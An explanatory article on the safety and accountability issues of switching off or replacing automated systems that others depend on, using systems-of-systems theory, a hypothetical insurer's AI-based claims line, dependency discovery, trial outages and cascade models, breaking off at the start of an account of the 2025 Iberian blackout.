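# Switching off or replacing an automated system that other systems depend on: safety and accountability in systems of systems

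## What a system of systems is, and why stopping one part affects the rest

A system of systems is a set of systems that work independently, under separate management, but together produce a result that none of them produces alone. Each member is called a constituent system. The internet is the usual example. Many organisations run its networks for their own purposes, and together these networks carry messages between any of them. Military air defences, which combine radars, missile batteries and command centres, are another example. Businesses increasingly rely on similar arrangements, in which one automated system feeds, checks or triggers the next, often in different companies. Switching off one system can halt work in organisations that its owner has never dealt with. It can also happen without warning, as it did on 12 June 2026 for everyone using two of Anthropic's AI models (Anthropic,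 *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access*, 2026).

### Maier's two criteria

Taken literally, "system of systems" covers nearly everything, since even a personal computer is made of systems (a disk drive, a monitor, a processor). In *Architecting Principles for Systems-of-Systems* (1998), the engineer Mark Maier proposed two criteria to narrow the term. The first is operational independence, meaning that each component could still do useful work for its own users if someone took the whole apart. The second is managerial independence, meaning that the components do run separately, with owners who acquire them separately and manage them, at least in part, for their own purposes.

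Maier's 1998 definition of a system of systems requires only that the parts can do useful work on their own and that they are managed independently, whatever their size or distance apart. An air defence network on a single warship can qualify if its elements come from independent developers and keep some independent command. A network spread over hundreds of square miles does not qualify if a single authority buys and runs it and has removed whatever would let the elements work alone. A missile never qualifies, however complex, because its motor and sensor do nothing useful apart. Later writers often refer to five "Maier criteria", adding geographical distribution, emergent behaviour and evolutionary development. The original two matter most to someone about to switch a part off, because they determine whether the other parts can carry on and who gets to decide.

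A system of systems differs from what Maier calls a monolithic system, such as one large system under one owner. That owner can, at least in principle, list every part, order any of them off and weigh the effect on the whole. A monolithic system is also cheaper, because components that can run alone duplicate one another's abilities, and a single owner trying to save money will remove the duplication. But that duplication lets the rest survive the loss of a part. Maier gives the example of air defences, which can fall back on many less integrated arrangements, down to a lone gunner with binoculars. Maier advises making every component removable without destroying the purpose of the whole, because when components have independent owners there is "no guarantee of their availability".

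Problems arise when an arrangement meets only one of the two criteria. Maier's example is the International Space Station in 1998. Different national space agencies were developing the components, so management was largely separate, but the components could do little without one another. One Russian component had to keep the assembly in orbit, and none of the others could fly without it. The organisation in charge of the whole station had limited influence over whether that component would arrive on schedule, or at all.

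### Who sees the whole, and who can stop it

Maier also classifies systems of systems by how much central authority they have, but acknowledges that the evidence for this classification is weaker. In a directed system of systems, a central manager runs the whole for a set purpose, and the components normally operate under that manager's direction. A collaborative one has a central body that cannot compel anyone, as with internet standards. A virtual one, such as the World Wide Web or a national economy, has neither a central authority nor an agreed purpose.

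Only a directed system of systems has anyone who could order the whole to stop. In the other kinds, each owner can switch off their own system, but the other owners can at most disconnect it from the network, which leaves it running. Large internet providers do this when they refuse to carry traffic that breaks the rules. Maier warns that builders often mistake a collaborative system of systems for a directed one, and then count on cooperation across administrative boundaries that does not reliably happen. A shutdown plan that relies on every other owner pausing their system on request makes this mistake.

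Knowledge and authority are both scattered across a system of systems. *Architecting Approaches for Systems of Systems*, in the systems engineering handbook SEBoK, notes that even the people who design the whole may have only partial knowledge of the constituent systems, and that each owner decides whether to change its own system, except in the directed kind. The owner of a single part will usually know even less. Some of the part's dependents, meaning the systems, organisations or people that rely on what it produces, will have a contract or at least be on a list. Others are undeclared dependents, which the owner doesn't know about, such as a team in another company that began copying a daily file years ago. *The "rise of the machine"* (German, Mitchell and Brownsword, 2017) counts the question of who owns a risk, and the patchwork of laws and regulators that apply to it, among the main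 safety problems of systems of systems.

### Safety as an emergent property

The safety engineer Nancy Leveson has argued for years that a system can't be made safe by having each owner make only its own part safe. Her *Engineering a Safer World* (2012) describes safety as an emergent property, which is a property of the whole that can't be determined by examining the parts separately. An engineer can measure a valve's reliability on a bench, as the probability that it does what its specification requires over a given time under given conditions. But the engineer can't tell whether the valve is safe without knowing what plant it is in and what the other valves are doing.

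The Mars Polar Lander, Leveson's best-known case, was lost because its software shut down the descent engines too early. The landing legs gave off spurious signals as they unfolded during the descent, which was normal and expected, but the software engineers had been told that such signals meant touchdown. The software therefore shut down the engines about 40 metres above the surface, according to Leveson and Thomas (2018) in *STPA Handbook*. The spacecraft crashed even though the legs and the software had both met their requirements.

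That spacecraft was one project, but a smaller case shows the same thing happening between systems with separate owners. Over a holiday weekend in May 2017, three cars from ReachNow, BMW's car-sharing service, got stuck on ferries in Washington State. ReachNow blamed a security feature that took effect when a car was moving with its engine off and its doors closed. A car being stolen by tow truck meets those conditions, and so does a car on a ferry. If ReachNow's explanation is right, the cars got stuck even though nothing had broken. The ferry operator, for its own security reasons, did not let passengers abandon a car on board. GeekWire, a technology news site, reported that two of the cars had to be towed off and that, according to one source, a customer spent four hours on the boat. Leveson and Thomas write that the incident brought the ferry system to a standstill, but the reporting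 at the time supports only that three cars got stuck.

ReachNow advised customers to keep its cars off the ferries or, failing that, to leave a door unlocked. More than three years later, a car from another service, GIG, would not restart on a ferry and kept 15 or 20 other vehicles from boarding, by a deckhand's estimate. The driver had stayed inside, as the ferry system was asking everyone to do during the pandemic, and had not locked the doors. GIG's anti-theft mechanism took effect when a car was unlocked with the ignition off, so the precaution ReachNow had recommended for its own cars triggered the mechanism in GIG's. The ferry system's spokesman had not heard of the incident when GeekWire asked about it.

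Such accidents can still be foreseeable. Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026), in *Unsafe at any AUC*, accept that safety is emergent but reject the idea that disasters are freak events. In the catastrophes they review, including Chernobyl and the loss of the space shuttle Challenger, people had known of the hazards beforehand and organisations had failed to act. They take emergence to mean that risk is easier to describe and reduce at the level of the whole system. Applying this to AI, they argue that a model's scores on tests of performance, fairness or "safety" are properties of a component, so good scores are necessary but do not establish that the system around the model is safe. Gradient Institute's *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) likewise states, "A collection of safe agents does not guarantee a safe collection of agents". German and colleagues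 argue that safety arguments for the components do not add up to a safety argument for the whole.

Hazard analysis, a structured search for the ways a system could cause a defined loss, can work instead. Leveson and Thomas define a loss as anything unacceptable to the people with a stake in the system, from a death to a leak of private data. A hazard is a state of the system that will lead to a loss if the surroundings are bad enough. A nuclear plant releasing radioactive material is in a hazardous state even if the wind carries the material away from people, and a system that is switched off can be in a hazardous state too.

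### An example: the claims line

Two kinds of software make these problems more pressing. The first is the hosted model, an AI model that its provider runs on its own computers and that customers call over a network. Customers have no copy of the model, so they cannot keep using it once the provider withdraws it.

An AI agent is software in which a language model plans, acts through tools and reacts to the results in a loop. Unlike a chatbot, which answers and then waits, an agent checks what its action achieved and changes course if things go wrong, as Gradient Institute's *New report examines risks and controls for AI agents* explains.

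A hypothetical insurer receives 10,000 claims a day and handles them with four automated systems. The Reader extracts the facts from each claim. The Fraud Scorer, trained on the Reader's output, rates those facts for signs of fraud. The Payer, an AI agent, pays the claim or refers it to staff, and the Monitor checks the payments. The Reader, the Payer and the Monitor all call the same hosted model. Staff can process 1,200 claims a day by hand.

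The company that supplies the hosted model is its provider, and the insurer, which uses it, is the deployer. By Maier's criteria the claims line is a mixed case, rather like the space station. The hosted model is independent in both senses, because it serves other customers and its provider manages it for the provider's own purposes. The four systems are much less independent, because one insurer manages them all and the Payer is of little use without facts to act on. The insurer can therefore order any of the four stopped, but it has no authority over the hosted model that three of them share.

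If the Reader alone stops, the Fraud Scorer still works but has nothing to rate, and the Payer soon has nothing to pay. This is failure propagation, the process by which a fault or stop in one system causes faults or stops in others. If the hosted model stops, the Reader, the Payer and the Monitor all stop too. This is a common-cause failure, in which several systems fail at once because they share a supplier, a model, a data source or a design.

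A shared part is most dangerous when one of the systems sharing it is the safeguard. Leveson and Thomas describe a 2013 aircraft battery malfunction in which fans and valves should have cleared the smoke. They could not do so effectively because the malfunction also shut down the unit that powered them. Similarly, in the claims line, a fault in the hosted model that leads the Payer to approve a bad claim may also lead the Monitor to pass the payment.

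When the whole line is off, the work passes to its fallback, the person, procedure or system that does the work while the usual system is off. Here the fallback is the staff, who can handle only 12 per cent of the claims, so the other 8,800 pile up each day. This complicates the choice of a safe state, the condition a system enters when it stops, chosen so that stopping does no harm. If the Payer stopped by referring every claim to staff, they could not keep up. A stop can also leave orphaned tasks, work that continues after the system that started it has been stopped. If the Payer has just instructed a bank to make a transfer, switching off the Payer does not cancel the transfer.

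### Kinds of stop

"Switching off" covers a temporary stop, after which the same system comes back; a withdrawal, which is permanent and leaves nothing in the system's place; and a replacement, in which another system takes over the work. Each may be planned, when the owner chooses the time, or forced, when a fault, a supplier or a public authority determines it.

| | Planned | Forced |
|---|---|---|
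| Temporary stop | The insurer pauses the Payer for a weekend to correct its payment rules | The hosted model goes down, and the Reader, Payer and Monitor halt |
| Withdrawal | The insurer retires the Fraud Scorer and does without fraud ratings | A court forbids the insurer to pay claims automatically |
| Replacement | The insurer buys a more accurate Reader | The provider retires the hosted model, and the insurer must move to another |

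A temporary stop needs a fallback that can last until the restart and a way to clear the backlog afterwards. A withdrawal forces those who depend on the system to find another source or give something up, so those whose dependence was undeclared tend to come forward late and angry.

A replacement keeps the work going but changes it. The move from the old system to the new one is called the cutover, and it may take a moment or several months. Returning to the earlier version after a change has gone wrong is called a rollback. The main danger is a regression, a case that the old system handled correctly and its replacement gets wrong. A replacement can also cause regressions in systems that use its output. The Fraud Scorer was trained on the old Reader's output, including any regular mistakes, so a new Reader that makes fewer of them could still make the Fraud Scorer's ratings less accurate.

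When a forced stop makes the hosted model unavailable, the provider may be unable at first to tell the insurer when, or whether, it will return. The insurer then has to decide whether to wait or begin a replacement, while the backlog grows by 8,800 claims a day.

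## Find out what depends on the system

An owner who plans to switch off a system needs a list of everything and everyone that relies on it. No existing record is likely to contain the whole list, so the owner has to compile it from several searches, each of which misses something.

### Where to look

The easiest dependents to find are those already on record because they have contracts, hold passwords or access keys, or subscribe to maintenance notices. These records go out of date, though, and some organisations never had good ones. When Microsoft prepared to move its internal systems to the cloud, its engineers did not always know who owned a server, according to the company's *Moving from a ‘Scream Test’ to holistic lifecycle management*.

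The owner can then use logs and other records to trace which programs contact the system and where its files go. This reveals programs that nobody declared. But the trace usually ends where the output leaves the owner's network. A log may show that another company downloads a file every night, but it won't show what that company does with the file. If several programs share one password, they look like a single user. A month of tracing will probably miss a program that runs once a year.

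Next, the owner should ask which organisations and people act on the output. For example, a manager may use the number of claims waiting each morning to decide how many temporary staff to hire. That manager depends on the claims line but appears in no log. The owner can find such a manager only through interviews, which work badly with people who don't know where their figures come from.

The owner should also look for shared suppliers by asking which companies, models, data sources and buildings each system on the list and each fallback relies on. A powerful customer can demand this information, as the Pentagon did when it ordered contractors to report their reliance on Anthropic's Claude. Some laws also require firms to keep registers of their suppliers. The suppliers' own suppliers are harder to identify.

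For the insurer's claims line, the search would produce something like this:

| Part of the line | What it relies on | Who relies on it | Calls the hosted model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reader | Incoming claims, the hosted model | Fraud Scorer, Payer | Yes |
| Fraud Scorer | The Reader's facts, both for its training and for its daily work | Payer | No |
| Payer | The Reader's facts, the fraud ratings, the hosted model, the bank | Customers, staff, Monitor | Yes |
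| Monitor | Records of payments, the hosted model | The insurer, as a check on the Payer | Yes |
| Staff | The claims that the Payer refers to them | Customers | No |

A log of calls to the hosted model would list the Reader, the Payer and the Monitor, but not the Fraud Scorer, which never calls the model. The Fraud Scorer still depends on the model because it uses the Reader's output. An engineer would find this dependency by tracing where the Reader's output goes.

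The Fraud Scorer's training creates a less obvious dependence. Suppose the provider updates the hosted model, and the Reader begins to fill in accident dates that it used to leave blank. If the Fraud Scorer learned to treat those blanks as a sign of fraud, it will miss some fraudulent claims, even though every call succeeds and the logs look normal. To anticipate this, the insurer has to ask how developers trained the Fraud Scorer, as well as what data it receives today.

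A table is enough for four systems. For larger arrangements, *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov, 2025) offers Agentology, a notation for diagramming interacting AI systems.

### Four kinds of interdependency

Engineers who trace data will find mostly data links, but systems can also depend on one another in other ways. The standard classification has four kinds of dependence and comes from research on infrastructure such as power grids and railways. Rinaldi, Peerenboom and Kelly (2001) proposed it in *Identifying, understanding, and analyzing critical infrastructure interdependencies*, after disruptions that included the 1998 failure of the Galaxy 4 telecommunications satellite and a long power crisis in California. They defined the four kinds for pairs of systems that rely on each other, but the kinds apply equally well when only one system relies on the other.

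Two systems are physically interdependent if each needs the other's material output, as a railway and a coal-fired power station do. They have a cyber interdependency if their state depends on information passed between them. Most links in the claims line are of this kind.

A geographic interdependency exists when one local event could disrupt several systems because they are close together. Rinaldi and colleagues give the example of a power line and a fibre-optic cable that run under the same bridge. The electricity has no effect on the messages in the cable, but damage to the bridge could cut both. An insurer that keeps its main system and its fallback in the same building has the same problem, and tracing the data that passes between them would not reveal it.

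All other interdependencies are logical, and they usually involve human decisions. When petrol is cheap, more holidaymakers drive, and the roads become congested. The claims line has logical dependencies too. If the Payer stops, customers whose money is late will telephone, and any staff who answer them will have less time to process claims. The fallback's capacity of 1,200 claims a day may therefore shrink just when the insurer needs it.

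Petit and Lewis (2016), in *Incorporating Logical Dependencies and Interdependencies into Infrastructure Analyses*, complained that assessments rarely included logical dependencies and that the field had pushed them into a catch-all category of "human factors". They recommended collecting budgets, staffing requirements, internal rules and training plans alongside the technical data. Someone planning a shutdown could start with the staffing plan, which may rest on an unstated assumption that the automated system is running.

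### Undeclared dependents in machine learning

Machine learning engineers have known about undeclared dependents since at least 2015, when *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems*, by Sculley, Holt and colleagues, described "undeclared consumers". A team makes a model's predictions widely available, perhaps by writing them to a log, and other teams feed them into their own systems without telling anyone. This can happen even when nobody is careless, because engineers with a deadline will use the most convenient signal available unless something stops them.

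Sculley and colleagues, all at Google, argued from experience with live systems, not from a survey, that data dependencies are harder to detect than code dependencies. Compilers and similar tools can automatically identify which code uses which, but comparable tools for data were much rarer.

"Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems" describes the principle "Changing Anything Changes Everything". A machine learning model mixes its inputs, so if the values of one input shift and the model learns from the new data, the weight it gives to all the others may shift too. Adding or removing an input, changing a setting, or choosing different training data can have the same effect. The owner of a system that supplies one input among fifty can't assume that withdrawing it will have a small effect.

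In one of their examples, a company changes its product numbering but keeps both the old and new numbers in its system to ease the transition. A model continues to use the old numbers for some products. A year later, somebody deletes the code that fills in the old numbers, which look redundant, and the model goes wrong.

Improving a model can also cause problems for the systems built on it. Teams sometimes train a second model to make small corrections to the first model's output, then a third to correct the second. Sculley and colleagues warn that such a chain can reach a deadlock, in which making any one model more accurate makes the whole system less accurate.

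These remedies work best before other systems come to depend on the one in question. Owners can restrict access by requiring every user to ask for it, and can agree on a level of service with each user. Teams can label their data sources so that software can trace who uses them. A team that relies on someone else's changing signal can keep a frozen copy and move to the new version after checking it, although the copy grows stale and maintaining several versions costs money.

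### Trial outages

If the owner never restricted access, switching the system off briefly and seeing who complains may be the only way to find the remaining dependents. The Lone Sysadmin's *Audit By Shutting Stuff Down* (2007) describes announcing a shutdown by notice, web page and meeting, and still having someone ask for the service back within an hour, or sometimes a month later. The blogger resolved to include a trial outage in every plan, with enough time to turn things back on.

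Software companies now routinely switch off a service for a short time to find out what depends on it, often calling this a "brownout". Before GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, stopped other programs from logging in with passwords, it blocked such logins for two three-hour periods on each of two days. According to GitHub's *Deprecating password authentication* (2020), this was meant to set off alerts in customers' systems and help them find calls that still used passwords. The periods fell within working hours in Europe or the United States, when somebody would be there to notice.

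A trial outage can also show that the plan is wrong. GitHub (2022) switched off some old addresses in its programming interface for 12 hours on 1 March 2022. It planned a 24-hour outage a week later and permanent removal a week after that. But it learned more about the effect on customers from the data and complaints that followed the first outage, and it paused the removal. It could do so only because it had left time between the trial and the final date.

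Trial outages can miss dependent systems too. Atlassian's *Deprecation notice* for Bitbucket, another code-hosting service, set out seven weeks of outages before the company removed an old type of password on 28 July 2026. The outages were to start at midnight, 06:00, 12:00 and 18:00 UTC every day, lasting 15 minutes each in the first week and five hours each in the last. The schedule was generous, but a short job that ran every day at 05:30 would have run outside every outage and failed for the first time on the day of removal. Varying the start times would have revealed the problem earlier.

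The comments beneath Atlassian's notice suggest that customers often don't understand how they depend on a system. The day before the outages began, one customer asked for a list of users who still relied on the old passwords. Another replaced its passwords after a failure on 9 June, thought the problem was solved, and had another failure on 18 June. A third had tested during several scheduled outages but had seen no interruptions since the first day, and wondered whether the outages were still happening.

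Jobs that run rarely are the hardest to detect. Microsoft's engineers, who called their version the "Scream Test", found that about 15 per cent of the company's machines were not in use, far more than they had expected. They also found machines that people needed for only a few days a month or at certain busy times of year, so a week without use is poor evidence that nobody needs a machine.

Some dependent systems will not report an error when the system is switched off. A program may keep running on yesterday's copy of a file, for example. The problem is worse with a safeguard. If the insurer switched off the Monitor for a day, payments would go out as usual and nobody would telephone, but bad payments would go out unchecked. The insurer could not judge from the lack of complaints whether it needs the Monitor.

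A trial outage is too dangerous if a dependent could suffer serious or irreversible harm before the owner restored the service. The owner does not know who the hidden dependents are, so they have to judge this by what people might plausibly use the output for. Pausing the Reader for an hour would delay about 420 claims, if claims arrive evenly around the clock, and the insurer could probably accept that. A hospital should not use a trial outage to find out who relies on its drug-dose calculations. No one should try it on a system they aren't sure they can restart.

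Even for a server that appears unused, the software company Red Hat advises giving repeated warnings through several channels, choosing a time when a shutdown would do the least harm, and preparing a recovery plan with tested backups. The advice on timing conflicts with the trial's purpose of finding dependents, because an outage at the quietest hour will also reveal the fewest of them. Starting with a quiet hour and moving to busier ones is a reasonable compromise.

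Where an outage is too risky, there are gentler methods:

- **Slow the system down.** Google's *Service Level Objectives* suggests limiting some requests as an alternative to taking a service offline. Google's concern is that users rely on the performance they actually get, whatever the owner has promised, so a service that almost never fails attracts users who can't cope without it.
- **Issue new access keys.** The owner asks every user to apply for a new key while the old ones continue to work. Anyone still using an old key after the deadline is probably an undeclared dependent, and the owner can trace them before cutting them off.
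- **Stop the service for one group at a time.** This limits the harm, but it finds only the dependents in that group.

Good records reduce the need for any of this. Microsoft now keeps better track of who owns each machine and checks every six months whether people still need it.

### Deciding where the map ends

When dependent systems belong to many organisations, mapping them could continue almost indefinitely. Segeren, van der Voort and Dobbe faced this problem when they studied Dutch social security in *Systemic Risks of Algorithms in Social Welfare* (2025). Two national agencies, UWV and SVB, administer benefits with the municipalities, and they all exchange data automatically through a network called SUWInet. The subject is sensitive in the Netherlands because algorithms played a part in a childcare benefits scandal that harmed many citizens.

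The researchers wanted to analyse hazards using STPA, the method in Leveson and Thomas's handbook. An STPA analysis normally covers one organisation or a few, so they began with an actor analysis, a method from policy research that identifies the parties to a problem, the formal relations between them, and each party's interests, views and resources. The actor analysis, which drew on documents and expert interviews, gave them a starting boundary for the hazard analysis. They then made diagrams of who controls what at two levels, across the organisations and inside each agency.

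SUWInet was a common factor in several processes. Agencies that share data may define the same term differently, or receive records that are wrong or late. A change in one agency's data can also have effects elsewhere, sometimes automatically. Segeren and colleagues recommend common definitions and a map of the interdependencies between systems and policies. They studied harm from algorithms in use, but an agency that planned to retire a database connected to SUWInet would need the same map.

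The actor analysis also showed that the new supervisor for algorithms had no formal powers at the time and had to rely on other regulators. In a shutdown, the owner of a dependent system may likewise be easy to identify but lack the authority, money or staff to move to something else.

Because of the wider boundary, Segeren and colleagues could state only general hazards, such as "Flawed information is used in algorithmic systems", and they left out specific safety constraints. They acknowledge that choosing what to exclude introduces subjectivity, though the interviews helped them see what mattered to the people involved. Anyone who maps dependents across organisations will have to make similar choices, and should write down what they left out and why.

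### Systems that their owners cannot see

Actor analysis depends on somebody knowing who the actors are. Chiodo and Müller (2025) argue in *The Problem of Algorithmic Collisions* that those who deploy an algorithm often can't find out which other algorithms it will interact with, because no comprehensive register exists.

In 2011, two booksellers on Amazon were using software to price the same biology book. One seller's program set its price at 0.9963 times the other's, and the other's program set its price at 1.270589 times the first's. Together they multiplied the price by about 1.266 each day, until it reached $23,698,655.93. The sellers had no contract and exchanged no data directly, since each program only read the other seller's public price.

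The spiral ended when one seller noticed, corrected the price and turned its software off. The other seller left its software running, and it was soon offering the book at 1.270589 times the new lowest price. Switching off one program had changed the other program's behavior, even though that program's owner hadn't touched it.

Chiodo and Müller propose a public register of important algorithmic systems, recording what each one does, who controls it and where it operates. They also propose licensing developers and deployers, which would make systems easier to find later and might require automatic shutoffs. They support this by counting possible pairs of systems. N systems form N(N − 1)/2 pairs, so 20 systems form 190. Halving the number of systems cuts the number of pairs to about a quarter, and making 10 per cent of the hidden systems visible would reduce the hidden interactions by 19 per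 cent.

This calculation is too optimistic for someone planning a shutdown, because it counts a pair as dealt with once either system is visible. If the insurer registers its Reader but the company that copies the Reader's output registers nothing, the insurer still doesn't know that the company relies on the Reader. The calculation also gives every pair equal weight, although Chiodo and Müller accept that some interactions are riskier than others.

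Chiodo and Müller largely concede the objections about cost and secrecy. They call a register of every algorithm "totally infeasible" and expect most companies to object that it would expose trade secrets. They therefore propose registering only the systems with the greatest risk or reach, perhaps starting with those that governments run, and revealing no more than necessary. For instance, it would help to know which cars on a road drive themselves, even if the manufacturers kept their methods secret. The Dutch government already has a public register of public-sector algorithms, but Segeren and colleagues note that the law did not require agencies to use it.

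A public map of which systems rely on which would help an attacker choose the one whose failure would do the most damage. Letting only regulators see the map would reduce that risk, but it would also prevent a small company from checking what its shutdown would break. The case for keeping records is much stronger within a single organisation. Microsoft's engineers found that knowing who owns each server speeds up the response to a break-in.

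## Work out how a failure or a stop would spread

A list of dependents shows an owner which systems a shutdown could reach, but not what it would do to them. One dependent may halt for lack of input, while another keeps running on bad data or disconnects itself to avoid damage. The owner can go through the map link by link and check for five mechanisms, each of which looks different to the people operating the systems. One mechanism often sets off another, as happened when Spain and Portugal lost power in April 2025.

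### Missing input and wrong input

The simplest mechanism is missing input: a system stops because something it needs no longer arrives. It can be recognised by the order in which systems run out of work or report errors, starting with the one next to the stopped system and continuing along the links. Any stock of finished work delays this. If the insurer stops the Reader at noon, the Fraud Scorer can go on rating claims that the Reader has already processed, so a ten-minute stop may have no effect further down the line, while a day-long stop halts work there. Recording how long the dependent system on each link can last without new input is therefore useful.

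The owner also needs to know what each dependent system does when its input is missing. Suppose the insurer stops the Fraud Scorer, and claims begin to reach the Payer without a fraud rating. If the Payer waits for the rating, nobody gets paid. If it refers unrated claims to staff, they will get far more than they can process. If it treats a blank rating as a low one, it will pay fraudulent claims that it used to refer. The outcome depends on a rule that a programmer may have written years ago without thinking about shutdowns.

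A blank read as a low rating is an example of wrong input accepted as right. The dependent system acts on the input because it arrives in the expected format, so no program reports an error. But the results drift. The share of claims paid may rise, for instance, or the average payment may change. Someone will notice only by comparing the results with their usual level or with a sample that staff have checked by hand. Shutdowns make this failure more likely because many programs fill the gap with a zero or a placeholder when they lose their source.

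### Load shifted to the survivors

When several systems share work and one stops, the others have to take over its share and may fail from overload, even though nothing is wrong with them or their input. The sign is that queues lengthen on systems of the same kind, which then fail one after another, usually at shorter and shorter intervals.

Suppose five servers can each handle 100 requests a second and are handling 80 each, or 400 in total. If one stops, the other four have to handle 100 each, which is their limit. If a second stops, the remaining three have to handle about 133 each, and all of them fail.

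More generally, if n identical systems each carry a load L and m of them stop, each remaining system must carry nL/(n − m), which must not exceed its capacity. Five servers with a capacity of 100 each can keep working after one stops if each carries a load of 80, but after two stop only if each carries 60 or less.

A planned stop uses up the spare capacity kept for accidents. If the owner takes one server down for maintenance, the other four have no spare capacity, and a single unexpected failure will bring down the rest. Adding a sixth server beforehand would leave four after one planned stop and one accident, which is enough to carry the load but leaves nothing to spare. Requests arrive unevenly, and a server at full capacity can't clear a queue. Programs that get no answer also tend to resend their requests, which adds to the load, and the problem can continue after its cause is gone,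 as it did at Amazon Web Services in October 2025.

The three overloaded servers fail only if they accept every request. If they turn away the 100 requests a second they can't handle, they can keep serving the other 300. Deliberately dropping some work, or some customers, to save the rest is called load shedding, and power grids do it automatically.

The loss of one power line can overload others. In July 2021, according to Power Magazine, the loss of two lines overloaded the other lines between France and Spain, until every link between the two countries had disconnected.

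### Protective disconnection

Many systems disconnect themselves when a reading passes a limit, to protect their own equipment or users. A system that has disconnected in this way still works, and its log records a crossed limit rather than a fault, though from outside it can look as if it has broken down. *The Race between Protection and Control* (Albustami, Almassalkhi and Taha, 2026) reports that about 1,500 megawatts of data-centre demand disconnected from the grid in this way after a fault in July 2024.

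Software has similar protections. A program may stop calling a service that has failed to answer several times, and a bank may block an account with unusual activity. If the Payer restarts after a day's stop and releases a day's payments within an hour, the bank's fraud controls could block the insurer's account. The block would be a sensible precaution, but the insurer's customers would still have to wait for their money.

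An owner should therefore find out the limits at which each dependent system will disconnect, and what the other systems would lose if it did. When a system that only consumes a shared resource disconnects, it may relieve the rest. But if it was also helping to keep a shared quantity steady, the remaining systems will be closer to their own limits.

### Common-cause failure

A common-cause failure shows up as several systems failing at about the same time, with no delay along the links of the map. The failures may skip systems that lie between the affected ones. If the Reader, the Payer and the Monitor all halt within a minute, while the Fraud Scorer still has claims to rate, the insurer should suspect the hosted model. If only the Reader had failed, the Payer would have kept running until it ran out of work.

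Common causes are harder to spot when each failure is small. Before the Iberian blackout, rooftop solar panels were disconnecting from the grid, but most of these installations were too small for grid operators to monitor. Data from two makers of inverters, the devices that connect panels to the grid, later showed that the disconnections closely followed rises in voltage on the main grid. Buying from different suppliers helps only if their products don't fail for the same reason, and AI models from different companies can make the same mistakes.

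### Why coupled networks can collapse suddenly

Tracing links one at a time works for four systems, but with thousands, researchers use simplified models of networks to study how failures spread. One of the best known, from *Catastrophic cascade of failures in interdependent networks* (Buldyrev, Parshani and colleagues, 2009), describes what happens when two networks depend on each other, as power stations and the computers that control them do.

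Their model has two networks, A and B, with the same very large number of nodes. Links within each network are random, and k is the average number of links per node. Each node in A is paired with one node in B, and if either fails, so does the other. A node also stops working if it is cut off from its network's giant component, the one connected part that contains a substantial share of the network's nodes.

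A cascade then runs as follows:

1. Some nodes in A fail at random, and their partners in B fail with them.
2. The failures break some of A's surviving nodes away from its giant component, so these nodes stop working too.
3. Their partners in B fail, which cuts other nodes off from B's giant component.
4. The partners of those nodes fail in A, and the process repeats until no more nodes are cut off or nothing is left.

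Let p be the share of nodes that survive the initial failure, and S the share still working at the end. In a single random network with an average of k links per node, a node works if it survives and at least one of its links leads to the giant component. This gives S = p(1 − e^(−kS)). When S is small, the right-hand side is approximately pkS, so the working share shrinks smoothly to zero as p falls towards 1/k.

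In the coupled case, a node and its partner must both have such a link, so the bracket is squared, which gives S = p(1 − e^(−kS))². When S is small, the right-hand side is approximately pk²S², which is far smaller than S, so a small working part cannot sustain itself. As p falls to about 2.4554/k, S shrinks to about 1.2564/k and then drops to zero.

A single network with an average of four links per node keeps a giant component until only 25 per cent of its nodes survive. Two coupled networks with the same average collapse when the surviving share falls to about 61 per cent. At that point, the share of nodes still working drops from some 31 per cent to practically none.

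| Average of four links per node | Single network | Two coupled networks |
|---|---|---|
| Surviving share at which the network falls apart | 25% | 61% |
| Share still working just before that | Close to zero | 31% |
| How the collapse happens | Gradually | Abruptly |

The equations also show why a cascade can be hard to judge while it is under way. Suppose 40 per cent of the nodes fail at the start. The share still working falls from 60 per cent to 53, then 43, 39, 36 and 34. The losses then shrink to about one and a half percentage points a stage before growing again, and after about fifteen stages no working nodes are left. An observer who saw the losses shrink might think the worst was over. If only 38 per cent had failed at the start, the cascade would have stopped with about 37 per cent of the nodes working.

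A single network with a few well-connected nodes, or hubs, and many poorly connected ones withstands random failures well, because most failures miss the hubs. In this model, two networks that depend on each other lose much of this protection, because a hub in one may rely on a poorly connected node in the other and fail with it. Buldyrev and colleagues found that, for the same average number of links, coupled networks were more vulnerable when the links were spread more unequally among the nodes. A company's most heavily used service could fail in the same way if it relied on an obscure one that nobody thought to protect.

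### What the network models leave out

Real systems differ from this model in important ways. Most have some kind of fallback, few depend on exactly one partner, and a part that is cut off from the rest may still do something useful. The model also has no quantities, such as electrical current or requests per second, so it can't represent overload.

Electrical engineers have objected to models of this type because they leave out the physics. In a grid, current divides among all available paths according to Ohm's and Kirchhoff's laws. Many network models pass a failed component's load to its nearest neighbours, but the current may instead take a distant route and leave one of those neighbours with no flow. In *Do topological models provide good information about electricity infrastructure vulnerability?*, Hines, Cotilla-Sanchez and Blumsack (2010) tested how much this matters by simulating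 random failures and deliberate attacks on 40 areas of the grid in eastern North America and on a standard test grid. For each simulation, they compared two measures based only on the pattern of connections with the size of the blackout in a model that included simplified physics.

The measures showed similar trends when averaged over many simulations, but agreed poorly for single events. Connectivity loss, one of the two simpler measures, is the average share of generators that a point on the grid can no longer reach. Its correlation with blackout size was 0.48 overall and only 0.21 for random failures, where 1 would be perfect agreement. Many disturbances with a connectivity loss below 10 per cent caused very large blackouts.

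The measures also gave different results for which points most needed protecting. Attacks on the points with the most links caused the greatest connectivity loss. In the model with physics, attacks on the points carrying the most power did the most damage. Disabling ten of those caused an average blackout of 72 per cent, compared with 20 per cent for ten random failures and 5 per cent for the ten points carrying the least power. The 5 per cent figure contradicted an earlier claim, which had attracted government and press attention, that attacks on lightly loaded points could cause disproportionately large failures.

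Hines and colleagues tested simpler measures than the model of Buldyrev and colleagues, and their own blackout model was also simplified, but their objection applies to any model that contains only connections. The 61 per cent figure therefore can't be taken as the safe limit for a real system. The coupled model still gives a reason to look for loops on the map, where two systems each need the other, and to expect that a loop may fail suddenly after coping well with smaller losses. Working out how much a particular system can lose requires knowing its actual flows and rules, including how the remaining servers share the work when one stops. The calculation with five servers assumed equal shares. Sending all the extra work to the nearest server instead would overload it after the first stop.

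### The Iberian blackout

At 12:33 pm on 28 April 2025, mainland Spain and Portugal lost all power. The blackout affected more than 50 million people, and restoring supply took up to 12 hours in Portugal and 16 in parts of Spain. An expert panel set up by ENTSO-E, the association of Europe's transmission system operators, published its final report in March 2026. According to the panel's media briefing, *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026), the blackout was Europe's most severe in over 20 years and the first caused by excessive voltage.

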